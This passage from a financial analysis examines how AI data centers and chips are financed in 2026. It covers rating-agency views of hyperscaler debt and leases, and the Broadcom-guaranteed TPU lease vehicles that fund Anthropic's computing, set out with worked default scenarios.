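S&P also came to expect a later recovery in cash flow. In a report from before July, which Fi-Desk's *Ratings & Analysis* summarized, S&P expected the five hyperscalers' capital spending to reach $1 trillion by 2029 and their cash flow to start recovering in 2027 or 2028. In August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast that all six companies it covered would spend more than their operations earned in both 2026 and 2027, and that cash flow would not recover until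 2029. Adding SpaceX to the group explains some of the higher spending but probably not the later recovery, since the forecast applies to each company.

S&P's models generally assume that revenue growth speeds up in 2028 while growth in capital spending slows. Outsiders can't check that assumption very well. Toby Nangle of the Financial Times noted that, according to S&P, none of the six companies reports what it earns on its AI investments (Nangle (2026), in *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?*).

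### Oracle's downgrade and Meta's warning

S&P took action on two of the five hyperscalers in 2026. On 9 July it cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB- because of its heavy capital spending, debt and long-term leases. On 30 October it changed the outlook on Meta's AA- rating from stable to negative, meaning a downgrade has become more likely. S&P thought Meta had fewer ways than its rivals to make money from AI, and expected it to spend more than it earned for several years. Meta disagreed, saying AI had already improved its advertising business and would create new sources of revenue.

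Eleven days before S&P changed Meta's outlook, Habib had said that a sell-off in AI bonds gave S&P no reason to change any ratings. The outlook change didn't contradict him, since Meta's rating stayed the same, but it shows how quickly S&P's view of a company can shift. Habib thought the main danger to hyperscalers' ratings was that profits would fall short of expectations.

S&P sets a limit for each company's debt as a multiple of EBITDA, the company's yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. The debt figure includes leases and other obligations that S&P thinks behave like debt. A company that exceeds its limit risks a downgrade. Nangle reported the limits for Microsoft and Oracle, and S&P's view of how far below their limits some of the other companies are.

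| Company | S&P rating after October 2026 | Position against S&P's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA | Limit of about 1 times EBITDA |
| Alphabet | AA+ | Most room of the group |
| Amazon | AA | On course to reach its limit by 2027 |
| Meta | AA-, negative outlook | Not stated |
| Oracle | BBB- | Limit of 4.5 times EBITDA |

Oracle's limit is much higher because its rating is much lower. A company with the top rating can take on little debt before losing it, but would remain a very safe borrower after a downgrade. A committee decides each rating, so a company that exceeds its limit may still avoid a downgrade.

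A lease can push a company over its limit without any new borrowing. For example, a hypothetical company with Oracle's limit of 4.5 times EBITDA might have EBITDA of $40 billion and debt of $160 billion, a ratio of 4. If data-center leases with a present value of $25 billion began, and S&P had not already counted them, the ratio would rise to 4.6. The company would need another $1.1 billion of yearly EBITDA to get back to 4.5. A productive data center could easily earn that, but one that opened late or stood half empty might not.

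One more downgrade would make Oracle's debt junk, including about $117 billion of dollar bonds in the main bond indexes. It could also lower the ratings of project debt that depends on Oracle's rent, such as the Michigan notes. But Oracle could lose its investment-grade rating and still pay its rent every month for 15 years.

Oracle published a plan on 28 October to reassure investors. It expects capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years and free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028, which ends in May 2028. It plans to raise no more than $20 billion by fiscal 2030, half from shares and half from debt. That sum looks small next to its building program partly because landlords borrow much of the construction money. Oracle will repay the landlords through rent, so the plan depends heavily on customers such as OpenAI paying Oracle.

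### Why most of the tenants can probably pay

A rough stress test suggests that the five companies as a group can afford their promises. If the roughly $1.09 trillion of unstarted leases ran for an average of 15 years, the rent would come to about $73 billion a year. If the companies had to pay for all $1.57 trillion of purchases within three years, those would cost $523 billion a year. Together, that is $596 billion a year, slightly less than the $644 billion that Moody's counted as cash flow after dividends. (The cash figure includes CoreWeave, which is small by comparison.)

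The three-year period is a guess, and a harsh one, since some purchase contracts probably last longer. The test also assumes the new data centers and chips bring in no extra money. But it leaves only $48 billion for other capital spending. If cash flow fell by 20%, the companies would be about $81 billion short each year. They could borrow that for a year or two without much trouble, since their adjusted debt is about $770 billion.

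The companies may never have to pay some of the promised money. A residual value guarantee costs nothing if the tenant renews or the building keeps its value, and a guarantee of another company's rent costs nothing if that company pays. Moody's said that not all the commitments would lead to cash payments. Even if all $137 billion of guarantees came due in the same year, they would use up about a fifth of the companies' cash flow for that year.

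Hyperscalers can also slow their spending growth. S&P forecast that Meta would invest more than $225 billion in 2027 and run $71 billion short. Meta could close that gap by investing about $154 billion instead, which is still more than the $135 billion to $145 billion it planned for 2026. How easily it could do this depends on how much of its 2027 spending it has already promised to suppliers.

RYT9's *มูดี้ส์คาดยอดใช้จ่าย AI พุ่งแตะ 1 ล้านล้านดอลล์*, a Thai summary of the November report, said Moody's thought most hyperscalers could handle more debt. Moody's was more worried about the banks, private credit funds and other investors that finance data centers, because it expected more of the risk to pass to them.

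This worry is consistent with the hyperscalers' financial strength. A company protects its own finances by signing a four-year lease instead of a 15-year one, and by leaving when it no longer needs the space. Unless there is a guarantee, the landlord's lenders then bear the loss. A tenant's ability to cut spending therefore reassures lenders only if the tenant would cut something other than the rent that repays them. It would probably cut new chips and new buildings first, since it can't cancel most existing leases. That would protect lenders to finished, fully leased sites and hurt developers that were counting on the next contract.

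Leasing also leaves hyperscalers with fewer options in an emergency than owning does. Moody's pointed out that a company can't sell a data center it rents or use it as security for a loan. A hyperscaler with too many leases would have to keep paying or find subtenants.

The totals for all five companies are misleading about Oracle, because the other companies' cash isn't available to pay Oracle's rent. Oracle has the lowest rating and the least internal cash flow for its size, and it would have trouble cutting its spending without breaking its promises to OpenAI. Lenders have good reason to expect rent from Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, but Oracle's ability to pay depends partly on OpenAI's success.

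### The evidence due by 2029

The first clear test is whether Oracle meets its own plan. If its free cash flow turns positive by May 2028 and it has raised no more money than it said it would, the doubts behind S&P's downgrade will look much weaker. If it needs a lot more money or the date slips, the lenders to its campuses, many of whose loans fall due around 2029, will have to judge how long it can keep paying.

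To pay without ever larger borrowing, the other hyperscalers would need AI revenue to grow faster and capital spending to slow in 2028, as S&P assumes. If spending slowed but revenue growth didn't pick up, they could still pay their existing rent and would have less reason to renew short leases.

Companies could answer part of the question sooner by publishing a table of what they must pay in each future year for leases and purchases, and what it would cost to cancel. Moody's also wants regular updates on how much a company expects to pay under its residual value guarantees, even when the lease will probably continue. For example, if the expected payment on Hyperion rose from almost nothing to several billion dollars before 2033, investors would know, before Meta had to decide whether to stay, that the campus was losing value.

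## Whether AI chips are sound collateral: the Anthropic financing

Most of the loans described so far depend on a building, but computers account for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus. Hyperscalers usually buy their own computers. Anthropic, which had annualized revenue of only about $9 billion at the end of 2025, found investors to buy them instead. In June 2026, the investors committed about $35 billion to a vehicle that owns AI chips and rents them to Anthropic. Apollo was still marketing the debt in late May, when ZeroHedge's headline mentioned it alongside a Moody's warning.

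### How fast the collateral loses value

Chips are harder to lend against than buildings because they have only a few years to earn back the loan. An old data center still has its shell and grid connection, which may have risen in value since it was built, while an old chip has to compete with newer ones that do more work for the same electricity. A lender can move chips to another site, but they earn nothing until the lender finds one with enough power and the right cooling.

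The tenant of the example project has $2.8 billion of computers. Suppose it had borrowed 90% of that amount, $2.52 billion, at 7% and repaid it over five years in equal yearly payments of $615 million. The table compares the loan with the computers' resale value, assuming that value falls by the same amount each year and reaches zero after either four or six years.

| End of year | Still owed | Resale value, four-year life | Resale value, six-year life |
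|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.52 billion | $2.80 billion | $2.80 billion |
| 1 | $2.08 billion | $2.10 billion | $2.33 billion |
| 2 | $1.61 billion | $1.40 billion | $1.87 billion |
| 3 | $1.11 billion | $0.70 billion | $1.40 billion |
| 4 | $0.57 billion | None | $0.93 billion |
| 5 | None | None | $0.47 billion |

If the computers last six years, the lender could sell them at any point and recover the whole loan. If they last four years, the lender would be about $210 million short after two years and $570 million short after four. If the payments were spread over 15 years, as the building owner's are, the tenant would still owe about $2.07 billion after four years, more than twice what the computers would be worth even if they lasted six years.

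Real prices won't fall in a straight line. A much better chip could halve the value of old ones within months. A shortage can raise their value, as the rise in H100 rents in early 2026 showed. The four-year life matches Moody's estimate for the most advanced work, but an old server may still be good enough for less demanding work. Since nobody knows which lifetime is right, lenders want either their money back within about five years or a promise from someone else to cover any shortfall. The Anthropic deal has both a five-year lease and such a promise.

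### The June deal

The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google developed with the chipmaker Broadcom. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes the deal. A special-purpose vehicle borrows from investors, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors have a claim on the racks.

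The investors release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the vehicle never owes much more than it has spent on racks that already exist. This protects lenders from the kind of delay that hurts a construction loan. Epoch AI expects the investors to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

The financing has four layers. Most of the buyer details in the table come from Bloomberg's reporting, as summarized for Wallstreetcn in *标杆“芯片融资”交易* (董, 2026).

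| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Buyers | Broadcom covers a shortfall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above Treasury bonds | A group of banks | Yes |
| A2 notes | $24 billion | 5.75% | Institutions including Apollo's insurer, Athene | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Not named | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | None | Atlas SP, Apollo's structured-finance firm | No |

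The equity is only about 2% of the total, compared with 21% in the example building. Banks accepted an interest rate one percentage point above what the American government pays because of Broadcom. They would hardly have done so if their only protection were that little equity and some used chips. The A1 and A2 notes have private ratings in the middle of the investment-grade range.

A2 investors accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than B investors do, which saves about $660 million a year when all $24 billion is outstanding. Epoch AI treats this difference as the most that Broadcom's support could be worth to A2 investors, because they would charge less than B investors anyway for being paid first.

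The average interest rate is probably about 6%. At that rate, repaying all $34.5 billion of debt in equal installments over five years would cost about $8.2 billion a year. Anthropic's actual payments may be somewhat lower, since the investors reportedly rely partly on the chips' long-term value.

### Why the reported totals differ

News reports in late May put the total at about $36 billion. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* listed planned tranches of $6 billion, $25 billion and $4.5 billion, totaling $35.5 billion. The A2 tranche closed $1 billion smaller than planned, so the debt was $34.5 billion, or $35.3 billion with the equity. Apollo (2026) rounded this to $35 billion when it announced the deal on 9 June.

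Broadcom's promise is also smaller than the $30 billion of notes it supports. In its quarterly report that month, Broadcom put its maximum exposure at $29 billion and said the amount would rise as racks arrived and fall as the customer paid. The most likely reason for the gap is that Anthropic will have repaid some of the debt on the first racks before the last ones arrive, so the senior notes may never reach $30 billion. If they did, as much as $1 billion might not be guaranteed.

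The report refers to Anthropic only as "a customer". *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by Cape Fear Advisors, identifies the customer as Anthropic by comparing several companies' filings. It also notes that the $29 billion is a gross figure, because accounting rules require a guarantor to state the most it could have to pay, without subtracting what it might recover by selling the collateral.

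### Who would lose in a default

If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The sale proceeds would go first to the A1 and A2 investors, and Broadcom would pay them anything they were still owed. The B investors would get only what was left of the proceeds, and the owner would come last.

Suppose Anthropic defaulted soon after the last racks arrived, when the vehicle owed $29 billion on the senior notes and $4.5 billion on the B notes. The sale prices in the table are invented.

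| Racks sell for | Owner loses | B investors lose | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 investors lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $0.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $9 billion | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $0.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $19 billion | Nothing |

The senior investors would lose money only if Broadcom couldn't pay, so they are in effect lending to Broadcom. The B investors are in effect lending to Anthropic, with the chips as modest extra security. In this example, the B investors would lose everything if the racks sold for $29 billion or less, a threshold only 18% below the $35.3 billion that the vehicle raised to buy them.

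Cape Fear Advisors found no estimate of the racks' resale value in any company's filings. TPUs may be harder to sell than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies have written software for them. Google would be an obvious buyer, but it might not want 1 GW of used racks just after a major customer had run out of money.

If computing were still scarce, Broadcom would probably do better to take over the lease and rent the racks to another AI company. The B investors might then keep getting paid too. A default caused by Anthropic's own mistakes would therefore be much less costly for everyone than one caused by a slump in demand for AI.

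### How good a tenant is Anthropic?

KBRA rated Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade, in June 2026. The rating was confidential until the Financial Times reported it in October. According to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026), Anthropic had given KBRA its revenue, adjusted operating income and a forecast for the second quarter, but no free cash flow or EBITDA. KBRA estimated those itself and used a risk score instead of a full financial model. Because KBRA had so little information, its rating is weak evidence for or against Anthropic's creditworthiness.

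Anthropic disclosed much more on 26 October, when it filed the prospectus for its planned share sale, *Form S-1* (2026). 字母榜 reported the main figures. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times the year-earlier figure, and the operating loss was $693 million. At the end of June, Anthropic had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, most of it from selling preferred shares earlier in the year.

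The prospectus also showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but that loss has little to do with whether Anthropic can pay its rent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the company's rising value forced it to record a higher value for notes that were due to become shares. He puts its cash flow for the same period at positive $3.9 billion.

These numbers are reassuring for the investors in the June deal. If Anthropic had no other bills, its cash could cover the lease payments of about $8.2 billion a year for 16 years. But it has promised much larger sums to other suppliers.

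| Supplier | Amount promised | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Mostly minimum payments, on contracts ending between 2033 and 2036 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | As for Google |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | As for Google |
| SpaceX's AI division | Up to $120.5 billion | Runs to 2029, with 90 days' notice to cancel after an initial period |
| Broadcom equipment leases | About $161.2 billion, before interest | Generally no right to cancel |

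These add up to about $551 billion. Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, so there must be other contracts or he counted some of these differently. The figure for the Broadcom leases is also uncertain, because 董 gives $125.2 billion, $36 billion less, in *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！*. The difference is very close to the size of the June deal, which the smaller figure may exclude.

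If the $800 billion were due evenly over eight years (a guess), Anthropic would owe $100 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion at an annual rate, so revenue would have to grow by half just to pay for computing. It grew almost that much, 45%, in the third quarter alone, but that was down from about 145% in the second. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its own obligations are fixed.

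Anthropic's banks have also asked for protection. In September, they raised its credit line from $3.25 billion to $15 billion but took its assets and those of some important subsidiaries as security. They will give up that security only if at least two of Moody's, S&P and Fitch rate Anthropic investment grade with a stable outlook and other conditions are met. If Anthropic went bankrupt, the banks would have first claim on the pledged assets, and the chip vehicle would have to rely mainly on its racks and on Broadcom.

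Blackstone had expected Anthropic to receive an investment-grade rating by the end of 2026, but by 30 October it thought the company might stay in the BB range even after selling shares. That range matches KBRA's rating and seems about right for a company with plenty of cash but a very short record of earning it.

Anthropic's credit also matters to the owners of buildings. Epoch AI counts about $15.2 billion of debt on five data centers that Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic, including River Bend, Meridian and WULF Compute's site in New York. A lender that held B notes and bonds from those projects would depend on Anthropic in each of those investments. Google's support protects part of the rent on the buildings, but not the B notes.

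The buildings also outlast the chips. Fluidstack's first lease in New York runs for ten years, while Anthropic's lease on the TPUs runs for five, so someone will need to buy a second set of chips to keep the building in use.

### A second deal, with more risk for investors

Dina (2026) reported in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* that Broadcom was already discussing another financing of more than $60 billion by August. In early October, Bloomberg described a plan for $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt. Broadcom announced the final amount, $63 billion, in *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), on the same day as Anthropic's prospectus. Broadcom will start delivering the chips in 2027.

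杨 noted in *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底* that the official announcement doesn't give the size of the senior debt. Press reports put it at either $42 billion or $43.5 billion. The larger figure fits the formula in Broadcom's filing, which caps Broadcom's support at 72.5% of the lease payments still owed, minus the price the racks sell for. If Anthropic owed $60 billion, 72.5% would be exactly $43.5 billion. If the racks then sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion and the junior lenders would get nothing from the sale.

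| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $35.3 billion, with equity | $63 billion |
| Debt that Broadcom supports | $30 billion | $42 billion to $43.5 billion |
| Supported share of the total | 85% | 67% to 69% |
| Junior debt without support | $4.5 billion | About $18 billion |
| Return on junior debt | 8.5% | Over 10% expected on Blackstone's $9 billion |

Investors are taking four times as much direct risk on Anthropic as they did in June, and charging more for it. The October senior debt of $43.5 billion and junior debt of $18 billion add up to $61.5 billion, which is $1.5 billion less than the deal's total. The difference could be equity, as in the June deal.

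The second deal nearly failed. 董 summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that some banks considered leaving because interest rates had risen and the AI debt market looked riskier. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, spent the last weekend negotiating with them and agreed to a higher interest rate and stronger protection against losses. The Journal also reported that Apollo had not finished selling the June debt to other investors, though an Apollo spokesperson said it had.

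The banks plan to sell about $21 billion of their loans as investment-grade bonds, possibly as early as the first quarter of 2027. They have promised Anthropic's vehicle a maximum interest rate, so they will lose money if investors want more than that. For example, if the bonds ran for five years with equal yearly payments and paid 6%, but investors wanted 7%, the banks would lose about $560 million. Such a loss would make the next deal of this kind more expensive, but it wouldn't endanger the banks.

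### What Moody's has said about chip loans

Moody's accepts that some debt backed by AI chips can be investment grade. In a 2026 webinar, its analysts discussed which features of new chip deals support such ratings.

Moody's doesn't seem to have rated the June notes. 董 doesn't name the agency that gave the senior tranches their private ratings, and no public Moody's rating of the deal has turned up. Moody's also hadn't published a rating of Anthropic by mid-October, when EconoTimes reported that the three large rating agencies would determine Anthropic's credit status after the share sale.

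In research dated 27 October, Moody's warned about circular financing among technology companies, chip suppliers and AI developers, according to 字母榜. This is the closest Moody's has come to giving an opinion on the deal. The Anthropic deals are a good example of such financing. Google sells the chips and owns about 14% of Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors, while Apollo arranged the June vehicle, owns its equity and bought some of its senior notes through Athene.

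### A strong guarantor or a supplier backing its own sales

Supporters of the deal think it moves the risk to a company that can bear it. Broadcom (2026) reported free cash flow of $13.7 billion for the quarter that ended in early August. In the worst case in the default table, it would owe $19 billion, which is less than five months of free cash flow at that rate. Fitch confirmed Broadcom's A- rating, with a positive outlook, the day after the October deal. Broadcom's guarantee resembles the one Meta gave for its Louisiana campus, and it let Anthropic borrow at rates Anthropic's own credit wouldn't justify. Apollo's Jamshid Ehsani, quoted by Quartz, called AI computing "one of the most compelling new asset classes in finance" because it has contracted income and growing demand.

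Critics call the arrangement circular financing. Broadcom earns money when the vehicle buys its chips, and the vehicle can afford them because Broadcom has promised to repay most of the vehicle's lenders if Anthropic doesn't. Capacity's *Inside the $35bn deal* (2026) describes this as a "new kind of vendor concentration risk". Suppliers have long helped customers pay for equipment, and this can be good business as long as the customers keep paying. But it makes Broadcom's sales look safer than they are, because the company books the revenue now and may have to give some of it back later.

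The guarantee has the same main weakness as Meta's, because an AI slump that made Anthropic default would also reduce the resale value of the racks and Broadcom's sales to other customers. Broadcom's five largest end customers provide about 45% of its revenue. As of May, it had committed to buy $128 billion of supplies, mostly inventory, by the end of its 2028 fiscal year, and it would still have to pay for them if customers stopped ordering.

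The senior investors face more risk if an Anthropic default makes Broadcom less likely to be able to pay. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Anthropic defaults and a 1% chance that Broadcom can't pay (both figures are invented). If the two events are unrelated, the chance that both happen is 0.1%. If Broadcom's chance of failing rises to 5% once Anthropic has defaulted, the combined chance is 0.5%. The notes would still be fairly safe, but an investor who treated the companies as unrelated would underestimate the chance of default by a factor of five.

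Broadcom could probably survive heavy losses on both deals. If Anthropic defaulted when Broadcom's exposure to each deal was at its maximum, and all the racks sold for 30% of their original cost, Broadcom would owe about $18 billion on the first deal and $26 billion on the second. The $44 billion total is about ten months of free cash flow at Broadcom's recent rate, or 19 months if the slump halved that rate. Broadcom's exposure is unlikely to peak on both deals at once, because Anthropic will be paying down the first lease while the later racks arrive.

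So the supporters have the better argument about the senior notes from June, but the critics' argument gets stronger with each new deal. Broadcom's maximum exposure on the two deals, about $72 billion, already exceeds the $66.7 billion of debt it had in May. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want the platform to finance more than 20 GW of computing by 2028 (Broadcom, 2026). At the June deal's cost per gigawatt, that would take nearly $700 billion, and Broadcom couldn't promise to cover most of that without risking its own rating. Later investors would have to accept less support, as those in the October deal already have, or find another guarantor. The banks' bond sale in early 2027 should show how much more investors want to be paid for accepting less support.
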